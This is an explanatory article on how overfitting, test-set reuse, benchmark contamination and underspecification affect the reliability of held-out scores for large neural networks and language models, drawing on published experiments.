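# Detecting overfitting and poor generalisation in very large neural networks beyond held-out accuracy

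## What do overfitting and generalisation mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as an image or a passage of text into an output such as a label or the next word. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs match a set of examples, the training data. A network generalises when it also does well on inputs outside the training data. It overfits, in the oldest sense of the word, when it matches the training data closely but does much worse on new inputs. The largest networks have billions of parameters or more and can store much of their training data, so a close match to those data is weak evidence that they generalise. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, called the held-out set or test set, and judge the network by its score on them. This method is sound under certain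 conditions, and much of the research on overfitting in large models studies what happens when those conditions fail.

### Training error, expected error and the gap between them

The definitions are easiest for a classifier, a network that assigns each input x to one of several classes. Suppose that a fixed source (a distribution, in statistical language) produces pairs of an input and its correct label, (x, y), each independently of the rest. The training data are n such pairs. For a trained classifier h, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the textbook quantities, which in plain notation come to this:

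- training error: r(h) = (number of training pairs with h(x) ≠ y) / n
- expected error: R(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new pair from the same source
- generalisation gap: G(h) = R(h) − r(h)

Accuracy is one minus error. A held-out set gives only an estimate of R(h), because calculating it exactly would require the whole distribution. A small gap does not prove that a classifier is good, since one that guesses at random has a gap near zero because it performs equally badly on training data and new data.

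Training usually minimises a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer, rather than the error count. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct answer. The loss is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01. Average loss can replace the error count in all three definitions, but loss and accuracy may then give different results. For example, if a network grows more confident in its few wrong answers, its held-out loss rises while its accuracy stays the same.

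### Why a held-out score normally works

Training error understates expected error because training adjusts the parameters to make it small. Held-out questions play no part in training, so the finished classifier has the same chance, 1 − R(h), of being right on each new question from the source, and its score behaves like the share of heads in a run of independent coin tosses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of such a score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the accuracy and n the number of questions, and the 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors on either side. At 90% accuracy on 10,000 independent questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, and the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. This margin doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it is the same for a linear model and a trillion-parameter model with the same accuracy.

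The formula is reliable only if the questions are independent and there are enough of them. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that correcting for this grouping tripled the standard error. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems, so the formula gives a margin of roughly 4.6 points at 90% accuracy. Even that figure is doubtful, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

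Other sources of error matter more than sampling error. A held-out score estimates performance in use only if the questions were absent from the training data, nobody used them to choose or tune the model, and they resemble the inputs the model will meet. If test questions or close equivalents have leaked into the training data (contamination), the score partly measures performance on training data. If developers have tried many models on the same questions and kept the best, its score is partly due to luck. If the model meets out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data, the score measures performance on the wrong source. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) calls the effect of test reuse the adaptivity gap and the effect of a changed source the distribution gap. The calculated margin of error stays at 0.6 points in all these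 cases, so it can't be used to detect them.

### Four things that go by the name of overfitting

People who say a model has overfitted may mean any of four things, which call for different evidence. The textbook meaning is a large generalisation gap, which a fresh held-out set from the same source will show. Test-set overfitting means that a score is too high because people repeatedly used the test to choose or tune models. This is a fault in the score more than in the model, and it can happen even if no model trained on a test question. New questions from the same source will also reveal it.

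Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples rather than about the pattern behind them. It need not hurt accuracy. For example, a language model that can reproduce a software licence word for word may be as good as any other at writing software. The remaining meaning is relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. A classifier might detect cows by the grass around them. If every photograph from the source shows cows on grass, so do the held-out photographs. The generalisation gap is then near zero, and the failure appears only when the classifier is given a photograph of a cow on a beach. Even a large, clean held-out set from the same source cannot reveal it.

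### Why the number of parameters does not settle the matter

A model with more parameters than training examples seems likely to overfit, and statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples, partly supports this expectation. The theory's central quantity is capacity, which measures how flexibly a whole class of models can fit arbitrary labels. One version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the capacity is finite, then with enough data the gap will probably be small for whichever model in the class training selects, and the guarantee gets stronger as capacity shrinks. But parameter count is only a rough proxy for capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can fit any labels on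 suitably placed points.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the question famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, replaced the training labels with random ones, and trained ordinary image networks on it without changing the settings. The networks fitted the random labels even though they had no relation to the pictures.

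| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, small version | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

These runs used no regularisation. Regularisation techniques discourage overfitting, and include weight decay, which penalises large parameter values, and random cropping, which creates extra training images. Adding both to Inception raised its test accuracy on true labels modestly, to about 89%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

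The architecture, parameter count, training method and number of examples are the same along each row of the table, yet Inception's gap rises from 14 points to 90, so no quantity that depends only on those things can predict the gap. The plain network has slightly more parameters than Inception and also fits the true labels perfectly, but its test accuracy is 33 points lower.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the labels. Training accuracy stayed perfect while test accuracy declined steadily as the fraction grew, so the networks were learning the remaining pattern and memorising the noise at the same time. This is a problem for any theory that guarantees a small gap between training and test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues show that if the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier errs with probability q, a network with zero training error has a gap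 of at least q, no matter how many examples it gets. The network may still be close to the best classifier available. Sterkenburg and colleagues call good performance on new data despite a perfect training fit "benign interpolation".

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) showed that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a model grows, a curve known as double descent. The first fall and rise form the U described in textbooks. Error falls while a larger model captures more of the pattern, then rises as the model starts to fit accidents of the sample. The second fall comes after the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. In one experiment, they fitted a sum of N fixed random waves to 10,000 handwritten digits, training only the strength of each wave.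 Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had no predictive ability, then fell as N increased and ended below the bottom of the U. Simple two-layer networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) behaved similarly.

Their explanation is that only one solution fits at the threshold, and it is usually erratic. A larger model has many exact fits, and the training method tends to produce one with small coefficients. In a toy example with ten data points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled size of the coefficient vector from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother.

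Double descent matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and that suitable regularisation removes it. The second descent also does not always last. In diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that every sufficiently expressive model turns back towards memorisation if training goes on long enough.

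### Are deep networks a special case?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that neither double descent nor the random-label result is peculiar to deep networks or calls for new theory. Wilson traces double descent back to work on simple models in 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model. A polynomial of order 150 reproduces the random-label result if its loss includes a penalty γʲwⱼ² on each coefficient wⱼ, with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers of x are penalised more heavily. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than current networks, reproduces the partly randomised CIFAR-10 experiment.

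These models share a "soft inductive bias", meaning that they rule out almost no solutions but are biased towards the simpler ones among those that fit the data. Wilson thinks that large networks have the same bias, and that it strengthens as they grow because simple solutions occupy a greater share of the parameter settings that fit. He cites as evidence a study in which researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones.

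Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the phenomena but dispute that networks generalise because they prefer simple solutions. Classical theorems connect the capacity of a class of models to the generalisation gap, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, which in any case depends on the language used to describe it. Without such a theorem, the explanation assumes that simple solutions suit the data, which is what needs explaining. Wilson does have a bound for individual models, but it is tight only when models that fit the data are also compressible, which Sterkenburg and colleagues consider an assumption about the world.

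Wilson's examples seem to settle the narrower point that a perfect fit to the training data is not in itself a symptom of poor generalisation, in deep networks or in other models. Why the inductive biases of networks suit real data is still an open question.

### How a language model's training differs

A classifier usually trains on each labelled example many times. A language model is first pretrained on plain text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true next token. Given enough text, the model trains on each passage only about once, so it hasn't yet trained on a batch when the loss is computed, and the training loss also serves as a held-out loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that a smoothed training loss matched the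 validation loss (the loss on held-out text that developers monitor during training) to within roughly its sampling error.

Overfitting returns when a model trains on the same text too many times. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model that made 100 passes, or epochs, over a small body of text had its lowest validation loss at epoch 16 and got steadily worse afterwards. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models and modelled the harm from repetition as an added loss. In its simplest form, this is P × R × N/U, where R is the number of repeat passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The harm therefore depends on the model's size relative to the data. It also depends on the training recipe through the factor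 P, which strong weight decay cut by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that on 200 million tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million under the usual weight decay, but the larger model did better when weight decay was about 30 times stronger.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of example responses. They often then use reinforcement learning, in which a second model that has learned human preferences scores the first model's outputs. During these stages, different measures of overfitting start to give conflicting results. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch of fine-tuning, yet more epochs improved human ratings. In *Post-Training Science for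 Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), validation loss rose after about two epochs, but the judged score on the task only held steady, and the ability to follow general instructions declined.

For a language model, the generalisation gap in the strict sense is the difference between its loss on training text and its loss on held-out text. Developers also publish benchmark accuracy, but the pretraining data are mostly ordinary text and the benchmark is a set of exam questions. There is therefore usually no training accuracy from the same source to compare it with.

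## When is a held-out test no longer unseen?

A held-out test can stop being unseen if developers choose models by their test scores (test-set overfitting) or if test examples get into the training data (contamination). Either can in theory make a score useless, but the measured effects of contamination have been much larger than those of test-set overfitting.

### Choosing models by their test score

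Suppose that 1,000 classifiers each answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its test score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 1,000 scores will be about 3.2 standard errors above 50%, or roughly 51.6%. A developer who publishes only that score overstates the classifier's accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points through chance alone, and the same classifier will score about 50% on new questions.

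The best score from luck alone rises slowly as coin-tossers are added, and even a million of them would push it only to about 52.4%. Test scores become more misleading when developers use them to design the next model, which is called adaptive reuse. If we reverse the answers of each of the same 1,000 coin-tossers that scored below 50%, then let all 1,000 vote on every question, the majority vote will score about 60% on the test but still 50% on new questions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rates. If developers fix k models before seeing any scores, the largest error in those models' scores on a test of n questions is of the order of √(log k / n). With adaptive reuse, it can be of the order of √(k / n).

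Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, because the voting trick uses only the scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, though most benchmarks still report unaltered scores. Thresholdout reports the training score unless the held-out score is noticeably different, in which case it reports the held-out score with random noise added.

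### Why reuse did little harm in image classification

By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests for almost a decade, so serious overfitting to these tests could be expected. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both tests by repeating the original procedures, with new photographs from the same sources and the same instructions for human labellers. Accuracy on the new tests was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

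The pattern across models doesn't fit test-set overfitting. If later models had scored higher because of luck on the old test, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, the rankings hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. They asked several workers whether each candidate photograph showed a given class, and used the answers to build three ImageNet tests. Compared with the original test, models scored 2 points higher on photographs that nearly all workers had selected, and 12 points lower on photographs with about the same selection rate as the original ones. Both sets had correct labels and came from the same pool, so small choices in collecting a test can change accuracy by 14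 points.

The experiment does not rule out that overfitting lowered every model's score by about the same number of points, which would leave the rankings unchanged. Checking this requires new questions from exactly the same source. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has such questions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

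Researchers have offered several compatible explanations for the gap between theory and practice. One is that the models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their errors had been independent. Chance mostly raises or lowers the scores of similar models together on a given test, so picking the best of them gains little. The number of classes also matters. In the voting trick each classifier has a 50% chance of being right, but with 1,000 classes a random guess is nearly always wrong and its score reveals much less. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of scores needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The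 paper's best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores.

Arora and Zhang put an upper limit on how much a model can overfit a reused test set. They imagine an expert who has learned nothing since the test set was created and must rebuild the model from a written description. If b bits are enough to describe the model, it can contain at most b bits of information about the test set, and its overfitting is at most of the order of √(b / n), where n is the number of test examples. They needed 426 bits to describe ResNet-152, a well-known image network, to an expert who already knew an earlier network called AlexNet. ResNet-152's observed error was 4.49% (counting an answer as wrong if the correct class was missing from its five best guesses), and the method puts its expected error below 7.4%. Without AlexNet as a starting point, the limit is 8.5%. The figures depend on how one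 counts the bits in an English sentence, but even the loosest count for this network gives a limit under 10%.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026) measured how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, they trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) using either a validation set or the test set. Using the test set raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three language tasks with smaller test sets. When every architecture was tuned on the test set, the best architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of nearly equal architectures swapped places. When only one architecture was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on the validation set, 18 of the 40 architectures overtook a rival that had previously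 beaten them.

Each search in this study tried just 30 random settings and never used one score to choose the next setting. The experiment therefore measures the mild kind of luck that comes from repeated independent tries. It gives little evidence about long adaptive searches, which are what theorists worry about.

### Duplicates that word matching cannot find

Contamination can have a far larger effect. In an extreme demonstration, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a small model trained on public test sets scored 92.0% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The best model on the comparison leaderboard scored 80.9%.

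Developers try to avoid accidental contamination by deleting test questions from their training data. They usually search for shared sequences of text, such as 13 words in a row for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of duplicate that such a search should catch. An exact duplicate contains the test question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate shares the question's underlying logic or algorithm, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, but its wording can be completely different. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of the language model Olmo 3 contain a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. The two have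 no long sequence in common, so a search for shared text misses them.

The researchers chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They took all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, together about 260 gigabytes, and converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test question, they took the closest 0.1% of training texts and had another language model judge whether a selection of these were semantic duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. When they applied the filters that developers use, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The number of duplicates is probably higher than they found, since the judging model missed many pairs that humans had marked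 as duplicates.

### What training on duplicates does to a score

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark at random into two halves, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" half), and tested it on the original questions from both. They also ran a control test from a related field. Besides MBPP, they used MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

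| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates: seen / unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen half | Control test: before / after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.8% / 86.2% | 28.3% / 29.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3% / 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1% / 49.3% |

The semantic duplicates in the table are newly generated stories for MuSR, rewritten exercises for MBPP and paraphrased puzzles for ZebraLogic. On MuSR, training on them raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, as much as training on exact copies did. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates barely changed the MuSR score, so a shared topic doesn't explain the gain. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, but those results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already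 trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles.

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in real training, so the researchers also estimated how often duplicates occur in real training data. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were true duplicates, or about 4 texts in 10,000 for each test question. They then fine-tuned three base models (pretrained only) on 10,000 ordinary examples, and repeated the run with 500 of these replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes over the data, the contaminated models scored higher than the clean ones on the other 125 MuSR questions, which had no duplicates in the training data. The difference was 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5, and 9.9 for Qwen3.

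The two Qwen results are more convincing than the Olmo result. The Olmo lead was absent after five passes, and part of it arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The "natural" contamination rate comes from MBPP, whose short exercises resemble a lot of ordinary code, while the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. The experiment therefore shows what contamination at MBPP's rate would do to MuSR, but it doesn't show that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

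A model can improve on the unseen half without getting better at reasoning anywhere else, even though it never trained on those questions or on rewordings of them. Both halves come from the same benchmark and share a format, a style of story and a few kinds of reasoning, which the model can pick up from one half and use on the other. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. In the textbook sense the model generalises very well, because its accuracy on the two halves of MuSR is almost identical. Its score is a fair estimate of how it will do on more MuSR questions, but it is a poor guide to its reasoning in general.

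A control test should separate the two, but the evidence here is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control for MuSR, where random guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. On HumanEval, the control for MBPP, its score rose by almost 12 points, so some of what the model learned from duplicates of MBPP seems to be useful elsewhere.

### Models that recite the test

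MuSR questions have short answers, but when a model must write out a whole solution, contamination can lead it to recite one from memory. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Up to about ten copies made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy rose sharply at around 100 copies, which would be about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so these models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use.

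Loss was much more sensitive than accuracy. With a single copy of the test in the training data, nearly every model's loss on the test fell below the lowest level that a fitted curve predicted for clean training, even with unlimited computing power.

The models' recall of memorised solutions was easily disrupted. A language model normally picks each token with some randomness, set by a number called the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the accuracy of lightly contaminated models but cut that of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, since one wrong token can stop a model from reciting the rest of a solution. The drop was largest for long solutions. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems reduced the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set.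 It increased the loss of models that had seen more, apparently because they forgot what they had memorised.

These models were tiny by current standards and could solve almost no MATH problems to begin with. Spiesberger and colleagues used models at least 20 times larger that already had some skill at the task, which may be why their gains spread to new questions.

Recitation also occurs in released models. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval,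 85% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80% of the school mathematics test GSM8K. It also repeated the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as answered wrongly. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points. The recalculated scores are too harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without memorising them. Reproducing a question also isn't always a sign of leakage. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, where questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has just been given one question can produce the other.

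Fine-tuned models also show traces of hidden tests. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a melody, it included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden grading tests. An automatic judge also found possible knowledge of hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

### How contamination is detected, and what each method misses

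If a model can recite a test question, that is strong evidence of contamination, but a model may also have learned from a question without being able to reproduce it, and strict matching misses paraphrases. Failure to recite is therefore only weak evidence that the test is clean. In multiple-choice tests, a related check is to hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that commercial models often guessed the exact wording. It is hard to see how a model could work out a particular wrong option from general knowledge, as it could a right answer.

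Other methods look for fainter signs, the simplest being an unusually low loss on the test. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens in each text, on the assumption that a text the model has trained on should contain few tokens with very low probability. Neither method distinguishes memorised text from text that is easy to predict, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that Min-K% also weakens when the contaminated text is a paraphrase. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested these methods on 11 base models whose training data are known. They measured how often each method gave a higher score to a dataset from the training data than to one from outside it. Loss did so 59% of the time and Min-K% 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

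A method called CoDeC did much better, with 96%. It places other examples from the same dataset before a text and checks whether they raise or lower the probability the model assigns to the text. Examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help, because they show the model the dataset's format and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the dataset, they add little and can interfere with recall. CoDeC needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which many companies don't reveal. Lau and colleagues adapted it to use only the model's output, by checking whether the added examples change a correct next token to a wrong one or the reverse. Their version reached 95%, and the signal mostly survived fine-tuning.

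The outside datasets in that comparison were all newer than the models' training data, so they may also have differed in content and style. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested methods on a harder task, distinguishing the part of a dataset that a model trained on from a held-out part of the same dataset. CoDeC flagged both parts as training data in all 32 checks, so it was right in only 16. It can detect that a model knows a kind of material, but not whether the model trained on the test questions themselves. Lau's version relies on the same effect and probably has the same weakness.

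Dataset inference did best on this task and was right in 28 of the 32 checks. It combines several weak signs of training over many texts and tests statistically whether they are stronger for the suspect texts than for texts the model has certainly never trained on. Suitable comparison texts can be hard to find, because a public benchmark may have no clean set of the same kind, and the method raises false alarms if the two sets differ in style. A version that generates artificial texts for the comparison was right in only 12 checks, because 2,000 texts were too few to train a good generator. Across all the experiments, which covered 25 models, the three methods gave the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases.

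Contamination during reinforcement learning is a further problem because it is harder to detect. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning make the training text more probable, and most detection methods rely on this. Reinforcement learning instead rewards successful answers that the model produces itself. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this leaves little for probability-based methods to detect. Spiesberger and colleagues found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data by searching the data directly, which outsiders cannot do for models whose training data are secret.

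## Why can models with equal test scores behave differently on new data?

Even a test that nobody has leaked or reused can fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of telling cows from camels in a collection of photographs where every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background would both label every training and held-out photograph correctly. A million more photographs from the same collection would not separate them, but one photograph of a cow in a desert would.

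The photographs also don't determine which rule is correct. Shape is a better guide than colour for recognising birds, but *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that preferring colour would make sense for traffic signs. Someone who knows what the classifier is for has to specify which feature it should prefer.

### Underspecification and shortcuts

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally good held-out scores. This matters when the models behave differently on inputs from another source. Lee and colleagues write the set of equally good models as

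F^ε = {f : L(f) ≤ ε}

where L(f) is the expected loss of model f on the training source and ε is a small number. If the loss is the error rate and ε is 1%, any two models in the set disagree on at most 2% of inputs from that source, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. On inputs from elsewhere there is no such limit. The two classifiers in the example never disagree about a cow on grass and always disagree about a cow on sand.

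The same problem occurs in a simple epidemic model that has no neural network. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately. For example, the rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the predicted peak depended on the starting value of D, and some predictions differed by orders of magnitude.

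The background in the cow photographs is a shortcut, but some shortcuts cause a different problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. One skin cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink that doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous. The doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink improves the held-out score, and the best-scoring model has to use it. All well-trained models should then fail in the same way when the ink is missing. The grass, by contrast, adds nothing to the score of a classifier that already recognises cows, so some training runs may learn to use it and others may not.

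An image classifier that relies on the background gets fresh photographs from the same source right, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem. Fresh test data can reveal fitted noise and contamination. A model that has fitted noise in its training labels does worse on fresh examples from the same source, and a model trained on leaked test questions usually does worse on fresh questions than on the leaked ones.

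### Retraining the same model with a different seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same model many times and changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal what a model relies on. If the models differ much more on a stress test than on the held-out test, the training data did not determine the behaviour that the stress test measures.

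The table gives their results for two image classifiers trained for ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a standard network, and BiT is a larger one pretrained on 300 million images. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Each cell gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Model | Runs | ImageNet | Pixelated images | Reduced contrast | ObjectNet |
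|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT | 30 | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Changing the random seed affected accuracy more than ten times as much on some corrupted images as on ordinary ones. The variation on ObjectNet was much smaller but still more than chance would produce. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs.

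The experiment on BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times on MNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the held-out test. In the training data, a sentence that follows from another often repeats its words, so counting shared words is a useful shortcut. A stress test called HANS contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge", although both sentences use the same words.

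The 100 models differed far more on most of the stress tests than on the held-out test. The rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and on HANS was only 0.07, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation with MNLI accuracy reached about 0.4 for sentences with spelling errors. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network often resembled each other, so the pretraining seed still had an effect after fine-tuning.

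A separate experiment used BERT models to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but they differed more in how closely their associations between gender and profession matched real employment figures, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. These correlations had almost no relation to accuracy, so models could do the task well without relying strongly on gender stereotypes about professions.

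Held-out accuracy is still useful despite these low correlations. The models' held-out scores were so close that chance could explain much of their order. BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on ImageNet and also did better on every stress test in the table. A large held-out lead is therefore some evidence of how models will compare on new kinds of input, but a lead of half a point is very weak evidence.

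### A recent speech model

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a speech transcription model, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All six runs started from identical parameters, so the random seed affected little besides the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript. The six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobook recordings, but spanned 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from a different source. The run with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice.

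The difference is partly because Common Voice is harder, and high error rates leave more room for variation. Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate. The ratio was 1.1% for clean audiobook recordings, 4.7% for harder ones and 18.6% for Common Voice, so the change of source seems to matter more than difficulty.

A larger test set does not reduce the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test of different accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the sampling error of one run's result became nine times smaller, but this variation hardly changed. The usual margin of error for a test score accounts only for the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that in one language-model fine-tuning project, the variation between training runs was about twice that margin.

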